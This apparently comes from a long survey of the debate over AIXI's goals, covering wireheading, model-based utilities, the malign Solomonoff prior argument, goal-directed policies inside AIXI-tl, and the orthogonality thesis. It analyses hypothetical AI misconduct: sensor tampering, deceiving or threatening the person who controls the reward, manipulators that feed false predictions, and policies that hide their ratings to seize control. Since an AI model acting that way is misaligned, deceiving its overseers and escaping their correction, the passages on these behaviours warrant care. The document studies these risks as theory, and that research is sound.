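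One commenter objected that Heinisch's proposal assumes the problem is already solved, because her utility function assigns a value to the world under every computable description of it. The commenter thought the proposal would work if AIXI's assumptions were true, with a computable environment and an agent outside it. But in a world at least as complex as the agent, no hypothesis would contain the world's true state. The agent would have to rely on approximations, which it would keep because they predict its percepts. A program that tracked only the average number of live cells in distant regions could predict every percept correctly and still be wrong about every glider there.

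Heinisch had argued that a clever agent would threaten or deceive the person who presses its reward button. A later commenter objected that this requires cheating to be easier than doing the task. The chess computer Deep Blue could not blackmail its programmers, however fast it ran, because it could only move chess pieces. The commenter also doubted that replacing the reward with a formula for the good of humanity would remove the problem, since any such formula has to run on transistors, which a sufficiently intelligent machine could manipulate.

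### Hibbard's two-step proposal

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, accepted that a goal about the world requires some assumptions about the world. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), he described an agent that first infers a model of its environment from its history, then computes utility from the model. If the agent blocks its own camera, an accurate model includes the blocked camera, so the agent gains nothing by blocking it.

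The agent has to learn the model, so the designer cannot refer to its variables by name. In Hibbard's method, the designer writes specifications, which the agent matches to structures in the model it has learned. Hibbard acknowledged that these specifications are prior assumptions about the environment, so the method won't work in arbitrary environments, but he thought it should work for agents designed to act in the physical world.

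For the coat that a designer wanted AIXI to keep dry, the specification might be "the quantity that goes up when it rains on the coat and down when the coat hangs near a heater". If the agent's model has a variable for the coat's wetness, that variable fits. But so does the reading of the moisture sensor in the collar, because it has always gone up and down with the wetness. If the agent matches the specification to the sensor's reading, it has a reason to tamper with the sensor. A better specification would add that the quantity causes the sensor's reading, so the model would have to distinguish the two. Matching a specification to a variable is much easier than finding a coat in an arbitrary program, but only because we have assumed that the model contains separate variables for such things.

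Four years later, Hibbard (2015) still relied on the method in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* to prevent self-delusion. He limited his agents to finite models, which he considered adequate for a finite universe. The book notes that people designed most of a self-driving car's environment model, which fits within what a passenger already knows about streets and traffic. Hibbard expected future systems to learn models of society that no human mind could understand. This would make the matching harder, because people would have to write specifications without being able to check what the agent had matched them to.

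Hibbard also thought that no set of rules could adequately describe people's values, and he wanted the agent to learn them statistically. This creates another loophole, because the agent could change people until they valued whatever was easiest to provide. To prevent this, he proposed a utility function that scores the world at one time using the values people have at another. If today's values are the standard, the agent gains nothing by changing what people want in thirty years.

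### The paperclip maker in the Game of Life

In 2012 a sceptic, Dmytry, challenged LessWrong to define a paperclip maker. He argued that practical AI systems have goals defined on their own internal representations, so wireheading is a perfectly valid way to achieve them. Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it) replied that he already knew how to build a paperclip maker in the Game of Life that did not seem to wirehead.

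Slepnev had described the machine in an earlier post, *Imagine a world where minds run on physics*. It is a computer made of live cells. Its program contains a description of the whole grid, including the computer itself, which is possible because a program can be written to contain its own code. In place of paperclips, Slepnev used blocks, which are squares of four live cells that never change. The program looks for a number *N* and a proof that writing *N* in a certain register will eventually leave the grid stable, with as many blocks as possible. It then writes *N* in the register and halts. A pair of glider guns connected to the register fires a pattern of gliders that depends on *N*, and the collisions build whatever the plan requires.

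The machine has no sensors, but Slepnev realised, to his surprise, that it would build some if its goal required them. Suppose the goal is to move a pattern 100 cells to the right and change nothing else. The pattern is not known in advance, so the program would presumably have to build something to examine it, such as a slow spaceship that detects the cell in front of it.

Dmytry's main objection was that the program might prove that a well-aimed glider would hit the part of its memory that defines the goal and make the goal evaluate to true. Dmytry asked why this would be an invalid solution. Slepnev answered that the program is solving a fixed equation about the grid, and that damaging the computer's copy of the equation doesn't change which numbers solve it.

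In an invented case, the guns build 900 blocks if *N* is 1. If *N* is 2, a glider hits the computer and changes its stored count to a million, but the grid has only one block. Slepnev's program compares 900 with 1 and chooses *N* = 1. A program that maximised the count stored in its memory would compare 900 with a million and choose *N* = 2. Dmytry's objection is correct for that program, but not for the one Slepnev described.

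Dmytry also argued that the computer takes up only a small part of the grid, so its model can't be complete and it can't distinguish between many different worlds. Slepnev replied that the program doesn't have to simulate the grid, because it can prove theorems about it. This is a good answer if the designer has supplied the exact laws and the starting position. But Dmytry thought that this designer would be hand-coding what the AI ought to learn, leaving very little for its intelligence to do.

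The design also avoids a difficulty by taking only one action, because nothing that happens to the program's memory matters once it has halted. That action might be to build a second machine that can sense things and modify itself, but someone replying in the thread admitted that leaving the whole problem to the first machine was "not really satisfying". In the comments on Slepnev's post, Vladimir Nesov warned that if each machine builds a slightly flawed successor, the errors could be fatal by the trillionth step. Slepnev thought that proofs would prevent this if the physics was perfectly known, because "math stays true even after a trillion steps". He agreed that they would not if the physics was unknown.

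Slepnev's design refutes the claim that every maximiser must wirehead. Its agent has a goal about its world and judges each action by what it would do to that world. But the design doesn't meet Yudkowsky's challenge, which was to leave the description of the world open. Dmytry was right that the hard part was done by hand, in writing the description, though this doesn't rule out an agent that could learn a description and find the blocks in it.

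### Goals that can change

A goal stored in a real machine's memory could also change through a fault or an edit. Heinisch considered three agents that know such a change is coming. The first judges the future by its present utility function. The second judges each step by the utility function it will have at that step, and the third judges everything by its final one.

She tested them with an offer that Orseau and Ring had devised, the Simpleton Gambit. If the agent accepts, its utility function will give it the maximum score forever, but it will become a machine that always takes the same action. The third agent always accepts. The second accepts if it expects to gain more from the maximum scores than it loses now. The first will carry on with its present task, and whether it accepts depends on whether its utility function favors or penalizes the change itself.

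Heinisch's complaint about the first agent was that it plans for opportunities it will not take. A commenter gave an example with two moves, where the agent's utility function changes after the first:

| Moves | Score before the change | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

An agent that ignores the change plays A, expecting to play A again and score 10. But by its second move it prefers B, so it plays B and scores −1 by its original standard. An agent that foresees its second move plays B first, then B again, and scores 1. The discussion produced a formula for this second agent, which keeps its present goal but predicts what its later selves will choose. Heinisch liked the formula but remarked that the agent was no longer really AIXI. Unlike AIXI, the agent has to predict its own decisions.

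### Which utilities have a best policy

Heinisch and Mennen published their ideas as blog posts. Wyeth and Hutter treated the subject rigorously in 2025, proving that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function over histories. Continuous here means that as a history gets longer, later events can change its utility less and less.

They show what can go wrong without this condition. An agent can press a button once, and receives 1 − 1/*t* for pressing it at step *t*. Pressing at step 2 is worth 0.5 and pressing at step 100 is worth 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, so there is no best policy, and an agent that keeps waiting gets nothing. Mennen had used almost the same example in 2012 and imposed a similar condition. As an alternative, Mennen proposed choosing a policy whose expected utility is within a tiny distance of the highest possible, and then sticking to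 it.

The condition excludes some natural goals. "See at least one glider, however long it takes" is not continuous, because a history without gliders could always produce one later. It becomes continuous if the value of a glider shrinks towards zero the later it appears.

Wyeth and Hutter also had to decide how to handle programs that stop printing percepts, which leave some probability unassigned. If we treat that probability as a chance of death, the designer has to assign a utility to every history that ends. They suggest that we could instead treat it as ignorance, since a program that stops printing may just have failed as a predictor. Their version of this approach assumes the worst possible continuation.

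The choice of interpretation can reverse the agent's decision. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is an even chance that the interaction ends instead. The first reward has weight 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on, so always taking action 1 is worth 1. If an ending represents death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If it represents ignorance, the agent assumes that rewards continue at the lowest possible level, which is 1 in this environment. This adds another 2/3, making action 2 worth 4/3, more than action 1. When the lowest possible reward is 0, the two interpretations give the same value.

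The pessimistic version has a mathematical advantage. If a computer can approach the utility function from below, it can also approach the best achievable value from below. This isn't true in general when endings are treated as deaths. But Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that an agent ought to be pessimistic about what it doesn't know, and they suggest that a well-justified way of redistributing the missing probability might be better. They also know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the real chance of death.

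One reason they give for extending AIXI is that people may want to specify an agent's utility function themselves, since an agent that maximises reward could seek power. Their theory covers what the agent should do once it has such a function. But to give it the goal of making gliders, somebody would first have to find a way to count the gliders in every program, and then use a conversion like Heinisch's to put that goal into the utility function.

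## Can the programs AIXI searches contain agents with goals?

Even if a designer can't give AIXI a goal about the world, some of the programs it weighs contain agents that have such goals. Some environment programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent life evolves in some of those universes. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the blog post *What does the universal prior actually look like?* that these simulated beings could influence anyone who used the simplicity prior for important decisions. If he is right, AIXI could end up serving goals that are not in its formula.

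### How simulated beings could gain influence

The argument depends on how short a program for a universe can be. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) estimates the length for a universe that follows the rules of the Game of Life. Those rules take 6 bytes in one programming language, or about 4 bytes of real information. Xu guessed that a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life would take 8 more, and allowed 2 for an instruction to read a certain cell at regular intervals. The total is roughly 16 bytes, though Xu considered anything from 10 to 1,000 reasonable. Evolution produces the intelligence, so the program doesn't have to describe it.

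In Christiano's argument, the inhabitants eventually discover that their physics is simple. They infer that agents elsewhere who use the simplicity prior must give some weight to the program that simulates the inhabitants, and that its output depends partly on what the inhabitants do. They work out the simplest ways to read bits out of their universe and take control of the places where those bits might be read. They also simulate other universes, look for agents about to make an important decision with the prior, and write out the data those agents have received. Their program then predicts correctly for a long time, so the evidence doesn't rule it out. When the decision comes, they write a false prediction that leads the agent to do what they want.

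Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then misleads need not be longer than one that always predicts well, because it contains no instruction to switch. The inhabitants decide when to mislead, and that decision follows from the same short laws as everything else they do.

Suppose AIXI has to decide whether to hand a factory over to a stranger. It assigns 90 per cent of its belief to the manipulators' program, which predicts a reward of 1 for handing over the factory and 0 for refusing. It assigns the other 10 per cent to an honest program, which predicts 0 for handing it over and 0.6 for refusing. Handing over the factory has an expected reward of 0.9 and refusing has 0.06, so AIXI hands it over. If the honest program is right, the next percept rules out the manipulators' program, but the stranger already has the factory. The beings inside the manipulators' program have a goal about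 the factory, but AIXI itself does not.

### Comparing the programs' lengths

The honest program must also simulate a universe, then find one camera in it and translate the camera's state into bits. Nothing in the laws of physics singles out that camera, so the instructions for finding it may be long. The manipulators can write their message wherever it is easiest to read. But they will probably write messages for many different agents, so their program needs extra bits to select the right one. With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

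| Part of the program | Honest | Manipulators' |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| Where and how to read the output | 150 bits | 50 bits |
| Which message to read | None | 60 bits |
| Total | 550 bits | 510 bits |

A difference of 40 bits gives the manipulators' program about a trillion times the weight of the honest one. The 60 bits select one message out of about 10¹⁸. If the manipulators wrote 10³⁰ messages, selecting one would take 100 bits, and the two programs would have equal weight.

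The manipulators therefore do better to concentrate on a few targets. Xu suggests that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough to interest them. They can also ignore agents whose universal machine makes the manipulators' own universe long to describe, which might leave between one in a million and one in a billion of them. Together these choices would save the manipulators 30 to 40 bits.

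Cole Wyeth long doubted the argument, but considering the Cartesian boundary partly changed his mind (*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, 2025). The simplicity prior does not assume that its data come from a sensor attached to a computer rather than from a dust cloud or the inside of a star, so a program without manipulators needs extra bits to specify this. The manipulators care only about decision-makers, so their program needs no extra bits for most of this information.

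Wyeth quotes a version of the argument by Wei Dai, another LessWrong user, in which a civilisation builds a trillion copies of the agent's planet. If each copy is as easy to locate as the original, the copies together have a trillion times the original's weight. Wyeth denies that running a trillion copies instead of one increases the weight that much. Picking out one copy among a trillion can take 40 extra bits, which would cancel the gain.

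He also says the manipulators' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have a great deal of computing power. Its inhabitants would have to care about other universes and might have to coordinate with rival manipulators. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice, though he no longer sees an obvious flaw in the logic. LessWrong's index *Malign Prior Arguments*, last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts on the subject, and his is the newest.

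### Finding the right output

In *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021), Michael Cohen doubted that the inhabitants could know where to write. Each Turing machine in his setup calculates on some tapes and writes its output on another, which it cannot read. The inhabitants exist in the calculation, and nothing on the output tape affects their world, so they can never observe which events cause the machine to write a 0 or a 1.

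In Cohen's example, the machine has 80 output instructions, and each is equally likely to write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. There are therefore 3⁸⁰ possible output rules, or about 10³⁸. He argued that the inhabitants can only guess which rule applies, however intelligent they are.

Christiano replied that most of these rules produce garbage and can be ignored. His argument depends on whether the remaining rules are more likely to read a particular camera on Earth or something that an advanced civilisation has made conspicuous. The civilisation could arrange matter in star-sized clumps, run experiments at unprecedented energies and build a quadrillion cameras, all carrying the same message. He conceded that the camera on Earth has the advantage of appearing earlier, when less is going on in the universe, but he considered this advantage small.

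Cohen then estimated how many bits each part of the manipulators' story would cost:

| What has to happen | Cohen's estimate |
|---|---|
| Beings with goals appear | 18 bits |
| The machine has not yet begun its output | 18 bits |
| They guess correctly which output they control | 40 bits |
| They decide to imitate data that matter to decision-makers elsewhere | 15 bits |
| They later decide to mislead | 5 bits |
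| Total | 96 bits |

He compared this with a program without manipulators that would directly select data that matter to decision-makers. It would have the manipulators' main advantage without their reason to deceive. He estimated that it would take 30 bits to specify, which would give it about 10²⁰ times the weight of the manipulators' program. He later reduced the 40 bits to 25, but the manipulators' program still needed 51 more bits than the alternative.

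These figures are guesses, and Cohen gave wide ranges for them. If each of the manipulators' figures were at the bottom of its range, they would total 47 bits, while the top of the range for the rival program was 100. Christiano also thought 20 bits for the last two decisions was surprisingly pessimistic, since it implies that only one such civilisation in a million would try. The dispute affects both AIXI and limited systems, because both need some rule for extracting percepts from a simulated world.

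### Predicting an agent that no program can run

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different objection in *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* (2024). No program can compute the simplicity prior, so beings inside a program cannot use it or simulate anyone who does. It is then unclear how they could search other universes for users of the prior.

A reply to nostalgebraist pointed out that algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency. The inhabitants may be able to learn enough about the prior's users to influence them without running the prior itself. They could also simulate AIXI's world up to the moment somebody switches AIXI on, since nothing before then is uncomputable. After that, they would not need to calculate AIXI's actions, because every environment program receives them as input. They would still have to find out where in their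 universe the actions arrive, which raises Cohen's problem again.

This objection doesn't apply to a computable system, because simulated beings with enough time could run an exact copy of it and test which false predictions would influence it most.

### The limit on total errors

The bound on a Solomonoff predictor's total error also limits how much error the manipulators can cause. If the honest 550-bit program in the table generates the data, the probabilities the predictor gives to wrong bits add up to at most about 380. According to a comment on *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, a bound of this kind requires only that the true environment has some weight. It therefore holds even if the manipulators start with a trillion times as much weight as the honest program.

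One reviewer of Xu's post concluded that with enough data, manipulators lose all their influence over a pure predictor. A program is removed once it makes a false prediction, so its inhabitants can't both mislead the predictor and keep their program's weight.

But the bound limits the number of errors, not the harm from each one. A reply to the review noted that manipulators could wait for an important decision whose result the predictor never sees. A single error would also be enough if it caused a catastrophe. Wyeth argues that moments that are simple to describe become rarer over time, so an agent should eventually learn that nobody intervenes at them, but the possibility of intervention could affect its decisions for many years before that.

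If AIXI's environment is computable, the bound still covers the percepts that follow the actions AIXI actually takes. The reviewer therefore went a little too far in thinking that the guarantee failed for AIXI because its actions affect its future data. But the bound doesn't cover predictions about actions AIXI never takes, so manipulators could threaten AIXI with a reward of 0 forever if it disobeyed them. The result would resemble Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, except that nobody would have chosen a strange universal machine. Wyeth notes that threats can remain credible longer than promises, because an agent that obeys a threat may never test it.

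### Systems with limited computation

The simplicity prior ignores running time, so AIXI gives a program full weight even if it simulates billions of years of evolution before printing anything. A predictor that excludes slow programs would exclude most of Christiano's manipulators. A commenter on Wyeth's post observed that it would usually exclude a faithful simulation of our own universe too, and would have to rely on shortcuts.

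*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) shows that a form of prediction with limited computation still satisfies a weaker version of the error bound. A critic in the comments on Wyeth's post objected that a fast program could itself be a predictor with goals, and could save its few errors for the moments when they mattered most. With enough data, ideal predictors that use different universal machines come to agree, so a machine that favours manipulators should matter less over time. Limited predictors may lack this protection, because *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that computable approximations don't always converge in this way.

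Vanessa Kosoy, who also reviewed Xu's post, thinks the problem is not specific to Solomonoff's prior. In Kosoy's view, an agent is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, has hypotheses that refer directly to its own percepts, and can reason well about which civilisations might simulate it. It could do this reasoning without running those simulations, just as an astronomer can draw conclusions about a galaxy without simulating every star. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, also thinks the argument doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction.

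Kosoy's remedy is infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory developed with Alexander Appel and discussed on the podcast AXRP (2022). Its hypotheses describe the universe without a "bridge rule", the instruction that translates a simulated universe into one agent's percepts. Manipulators get most of their advantage from having a shorter bridge rule, so removing the rule should greatly reduce that advantage. Kosoy accepts that some malign hypotheses would remain. A participant in the same discussion doubted that this solved the problem, but thought the problem unlikely to matter much for realistic systems, because a system that finds and runs a hypothesis much more intelligent than itself could have put that computing power to better use by making itself more intelligent.

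Cohen and Hutter call Christiano's case the "Cartesian Demon Argument" in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. It is one of six arguments they try to rebut in defending systems that learn by imitating people. Christiano thinks only that it might be correct for real systems. All of this is informal reasoning about systems nobody has built, and no experiment bears on it directly.

### Goals among AIXI-tl's policies

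An agent with a goal could influence AIXI-tl more directly than it could influence AIXI. In AIXI, simulated beings affect the action only through what their program predicts. AIXI-tl takes the action chosen by the policy with the highest rating, and that policy might have its own utility function over states of the world.

The required proof that a policy never overrates itself excludes any policy that would gain control by overstating the reward it can expect. Suppose a policy wants to fill the world with paperclips. Its expected average reward would be 0.9 per cycle if it ignored paperclips, but is only 0.8 if it also makes them. Since it does make them, it cannot rate itself above 0.8. If another eligible policy does the same work without making paperclips and can provably rate itself at 0.85, AIXI-tl will not choose the paperclip maker.

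But the proof doesn't exclude the goal itself. If no rival has a provable rating above 0.7, the paperclip maker wins with a rating of 0.8, even though making paperclips reduces AIXI-tl's reward. A goal that doesn't reduce reward is even harder to exclude. We could take any successful policy and add a rule to follow whichever of two equally rated plans makes more paperclips. The new policy could rate itself as highly as the old one, if it fits within the limits on length and time and still has a short enough proof. AIXI-tl would then choose between them by its own rule for ties. Effects after the horizon never reduce reward, so a policy could also use its last actions to pursue any goal.

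The condition also doesn't stop a policy from underrating itself. A policy could report 0 for a thousand cycles while keeping notes on the history, then report its full provable rating when doing so suited its goal. It would gain control only if no rival had a higher rating then.

Such a policy would have real-world volition in the sense used here, and reward would be an instrumental goal for it, since high ratings put it in control. It also doesn't have to find gliders or paperclips in every possible program, because it can contain a single model of the world with paperclips already labelled. There is no reason to think that policies like this would usually win, because a goal about the world doesn't raise a policy's rating and may make the proof longer.

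The proof condition doesn't remove Christiano's manipulators either, because "expected reward" means the average under the simplicity prior. If their programs dominate that average, a policy that obeys them has a high expected reward, and a proof of this would be valid. The limits on time and proof length offer some protection, since a policy can count the promised reward only if it can establish that reward without running a whole universe.

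Finally, the proofs concern what a program outputs on an ideal computer. A commenter on Wyeth's post warned that real programs might try to trick the hardware they run on. AIXI-tl runs all its eligible policies at every cycle, including those it never selects, so a policy that could disturb the machine's memory would not need a high rating to have an effect.

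## How AIXI differs from the superintelligences people imagine

If a paperclip-making policy took control of AIXI-tl, the system would resemble the machine in the best-known warnings about superintelligence. Otherwise, AIXI and AIXI-tl resemble that machine much less.

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the standard account of how a superintelligent agent would behave. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Besides the orthogonality thesis, he defends an "instrumental convergence" thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and maximising the number of paperclips in the part of the universe that the agent could ever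 affect. Armstrong likewise expects more power and intelligence to be generally useful to an agent, whatever its final goal.

| | AIXI | AIXI-tl | Bostrom's superintelligent agent | Paperclip maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it maximises | Expected total reward up to the horizon | A provable underestimate of that total | Almost any final goal | The number of real paperclips |
| Model of itself | Can model its hardware, but not its own choice of actions | The same | Good enough to protect its existence and its goal | The same |
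| Where it runs | On no possible computer, and outside its environment by assumption | On a computer in principle, but still outside its environment by assumption | On physical machines, which it can leave or copy itself from | The same |
| Cost | Unlimited computation | About *t* × 2ˡ steps per cycle, after an even longer set-up | Unspecified, but low enough for somebody to run it | The same |
| Self-improvement | None, since more computation would change nothing | None, since its limits are fixed | Usually, as a means to its goal | Yes, if it leads to more paperclips |
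| Resources | Seeks them only if they raise its expected reward | The same, as far as its policies can prove the gain | Usually seeks them, as a means to its goal | Seeks them as tools and as raw material |

### Self-improvement, survival and resources

Unlike the superintelligences in many stories, which begin by making themselves smarter, AIXI has nothing to gain from doing so, because it already weighs every environment program and every possible future before each action. A faster processor would give it the same answers. It could still use better information, so it might build a telescope.

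AIXI-tl would do better with higher limits on time and program length, but its algorithm gives it no reason to raise them. Each policy's rating estimates the reward from continuing to follow that same policy, so it doesn't include the extra reward a better successor would earn. A policy could have a second computer built in the outside world and read the results through its sensors, which would give AIXI-tl a powerful tool but leave its own limits unchanged.

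Bostrom's agent would also protect its final goal, since an agent that stopped wanting paperclips would probably make fewer of them. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent that rewrites its goal and lets others check the new one so that they will trust it to keep a bargain. The robot in the trader game needed to do something similar, but AIXI-tl could not. AIXI has much less reason to guard its program than Bostrom's agent does.

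Software that can copy itself doesn't need to protect any particular machine, and Bostrom suggests that for such agents the survival of the goal may matter more than the survival of the body. AIXI, however, counts only the rewards that arrive through its own input channel, so a copy with a separate channel would be useful to it only if the copy helped keep the original's rewards high.

A paperclip maximiser can always use more matter, because it makes paperclips from matter. AIXI's reward usually has a maximum, so once AIXI is nearly certain to get that maximum, further resources add very little. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that even this small gain could bring a reward maximiser into conflict with people. Their argument needs assumptions about the world, whereas the paperclip maximiser's interest in matter follows from its goal.

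### How Legg and Hutter measure intelligence

People often call AIXI the most intelligent possible agent because of a measure that Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected definitions by psychologists and concluded that most of them describe an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

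Here *π* is the agent's policy and *μ* is an environment. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1.

Suppose there were only two environments, one of 3 bits and one of 5. An agent with an expected reward of 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second scores 1/8 × 0.8 + 1/32 × 0.4 = 0.1125. A specialist with an expected reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second scores about 0.03. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low for the same reason. It excels in one fairly complicated environment but fails in simple ones, where a program that kept a table of which actions had led to reward would do better.

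No agent can score higher than AIXI on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but this tells us little about AIXI, because they derived the measure from AIXI's equations. The measure gives simple environments more weight, and anyone who rejects that weighting can reject the ranking. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weighting.

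Legg and Hutter defend the appeal to simplicity with a game in which a stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. The player wins each note by saying "yes" and loses it by saying "no". By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will say "yes" without hesitation, but the stranger has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says "yes" to that note. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider "yes" the intelligent answer, because it was the best choice given what the player knew. The example is persuasive about this game, but it doesn't establish which programming language to use when measuring simplicity, and Leike and Hutter showed that the scores depend heavily on that choice.

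### Whether the highest score requires a lasting goal

Legg and Hutter's measure requires goals because they thought nobody could observe the intelligence of an agent that pursued nothing. They considered building a goal into each agent, but this would have limited the agent to that goal. They also considered explaining the goal in words, but some fairly intelligent agents, such as dogs, would not understand. They chose a reward signal instead. A dog that works for treats has a fixed goal in a narrow sense, but its trainer can use the treats to teach it almost any trick.

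An agent needs patience to get a high score. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, a player can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Resting for the first two turns earns about 0.05, while climbing and sliding earns 0.25. An agent that looks only at its next reward never climbs. Legg and Hutter also rejected any fixed limit on how far ahead an agent should look, because any limit would be too short for some task. The top-scoring agent therefore has to act throughout its life as if it were maximising total reward.

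A lasting goal about the world would usually lower AIXI's score, and AIXI doesn't need one. Take two environments with 10-bit descriptions, one that rewards the agent for making paperclips and one that rewards it for melting them. An agent that follows the reward might lose a tenth of the available reward while finding out which environment it is in, and so get 0.9 in each. A paperclip maximiser gets 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Each environment has a weight of 1/1,024, so together they add 1.8/1,024 to the reward-follower's score and 1/1,024 to the paperclip maximiser's.

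A cunning paperclip maximiser might melt paperclips for a while if it expected to be able to make more later. Its score would suffer only in environments where it eventually gave up some reward in exchange for paperclips. The score depends only on what an agent does, so an imaginary infinite table listing AIXI's action for every history would also get the top score, even though it would not calculate reward. The same behaviour could therefore come from very different motives or from none.

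### Armstrong's use of AIXI, and Yudkowsky's correction

Armstrong used AIXI to defend a restricted version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He excludes goals that are too complicated to store or that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He was answering philosophers who think that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out the right morality and follow it.

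Armstrong first claims that we can pair any measurable goal with a signal that rewards the agent for achieving it. AIXI is the best possible maximiser of reward signals, and it works equally well with any of them. Since nobody can build AIXI, he then imagines asking an AIXI-like agent to design a practical AI with the same goal. If the agent could succeed, even in a thought experiment, then such an AI can exist in our world.

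An earlier draft of the paper called AIXI the best of all *utility function* maximisers. Yudkowsky objected that this was false because AIXI can maximise only a function of its sensory input, a point he also made to Karnofsky. The published paper refers to "reward signal maximisers" instead, and a footnote sets aside the problem of connecting a measurement to the thing measured. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work, makes Yudkowsky's point about AIXI-tl and says it would be hard to adapt to the goal of creating huge diamonds.

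This change corrects the statement about AIXI but weakens the argument. Suppose the reward comes from a device that counts paperclips as they leave a factory. AIXI's goal is a high count. If we asked it to design a practical AI for the same goal, that AI would be good at keeping the count high, whether by making paperclips or by interfering with the device. The thought experiment would show that an AI skilled at raising the count can exist, but we would need another argument to show that one skilled at making paperclips can.

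AIXI remains good evidence for part of what Armstrong wanted to show. The same formula would play chess to win or to lose, depending on which was rewarded, and even unlimited skill at prediction would never lead it to pursue a kinder reward. So AIXI refutes the idea that enough intelligence always leads to morality, if maximising a reward counts as having a goal.

The thesis has to rely on other examples for goals about the world. Arbital stresses that the thesis requires only one possible agent for each goal, not that every design suit every goal. Slepnev's block-building machine is one such agent, although its designer has to supply the laws and starting position of its universe. Armstrong also describes a supercomputer outside the universe that understands the laws of physics and advises an obedient agent inside it. This adviser avoids much of Yudkowsky's objection because it starts with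 a description of the world. Armstrong's strongest argument may be that people's actual goals already vary enormously. He says that anyone who denies the thesis would have to name a goal that a highly motivated society could not build into an efficient AI in a million years.

None of this shows which goals future systems are likely to have. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that the word "orthogonality" suggests a statistical claim, that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, when the arguments support only a claim about what is possible. Armstrong acknowledged part of this difference, writing that his results do not prove the thesis for agents that people could build.

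### AIXI as the end of a scale

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein and colleagues, 2026) discusses real progress in AI using a scale based loosely on Legg and Hutter's measure. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as a median person at most mental tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. AIXI is the fixed upper end of the scale, which no computer can reach.

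A superintelligence of the kind people imagine might consist of millions of copies that act in parallel and share what they learn. It would be limited by the speed of light, the energy that computing requires, and the time that experiments take. AIXI is a single agent with one stream of percepts, and none of these limits restricts its calculations. Genewein and colleagues use AIXI to establish, for example, how little data any learner could manage with on average across all computable worlds.

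Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the familiar problems that AIXI is incomputable and missing from its own hypotheses. They add that average performance over all computable worlds may not be the right measure of usefulness in ours, though restricting the set of worlds would require strong assumptions. The theory has had little influence on modern AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, which sets limits for engines but doesn't explain how to build one, and they think engineers may build a superintelligence before anyone unites the theory with practice.

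They also warn against comparing AIXI with a finished language model. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so we should compare it with the whole procedure that produces the model, including the network's design and the training method. Before comparing it with the finished model, we should give AIXI the same training data. A more specialised system might still beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but AIXI would eventually do better as the set grew to include more kinds of task.

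Today's AI systems resemble AIXI most closely in how they predict. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large network to predict text is a limited approximation of Solomonoff's method. Following AIXI's example, one could turn such a predictor into an agent by adding explicit planning. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much today's systems already plan, either through added software or because training with rewards has taught the network to plan on its own. A network that does plan might be pursuing something other than reward.

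### Turner's case that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that training on reward usually won't produce an agent that seeks reward. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. AIXI meets this definition, and Turner agrees that it would kill people and wirehead unless its reward were something like a constant. But he knows of no real training method whose systems approach AIXI or AIXI-tl as they improve.

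He imagines a robot that picks up litter while a person presses a button each time some lands in the bin. Each press strengthens whatever processes in the robot's network led to that action. These will mostly be about litter, arms and bins, since the robot was dealing with those at the time. Suppose the robot later learns that the button causes these changes. Pressing it would make the robot more inclined to press it again, but nothing in its training so far has given it a reason to want that. If it has come to care about clearing litter, it may avoid the button, because if it became obsessed with buttons it would leave litter on the ground.

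In response to the common objection that training selects agents for high reward, Turner says that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot works only in a blue room, its rewards always come with blue walls, but nobody expects it to value blue walls. He also rejects the appeal to theorems that certain learning methods always end with a reward-maximising policy, because those theorems assume that the agent explores thoroughly enough to discover every large reward. A real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself, and a sensible one might never try wireheading.

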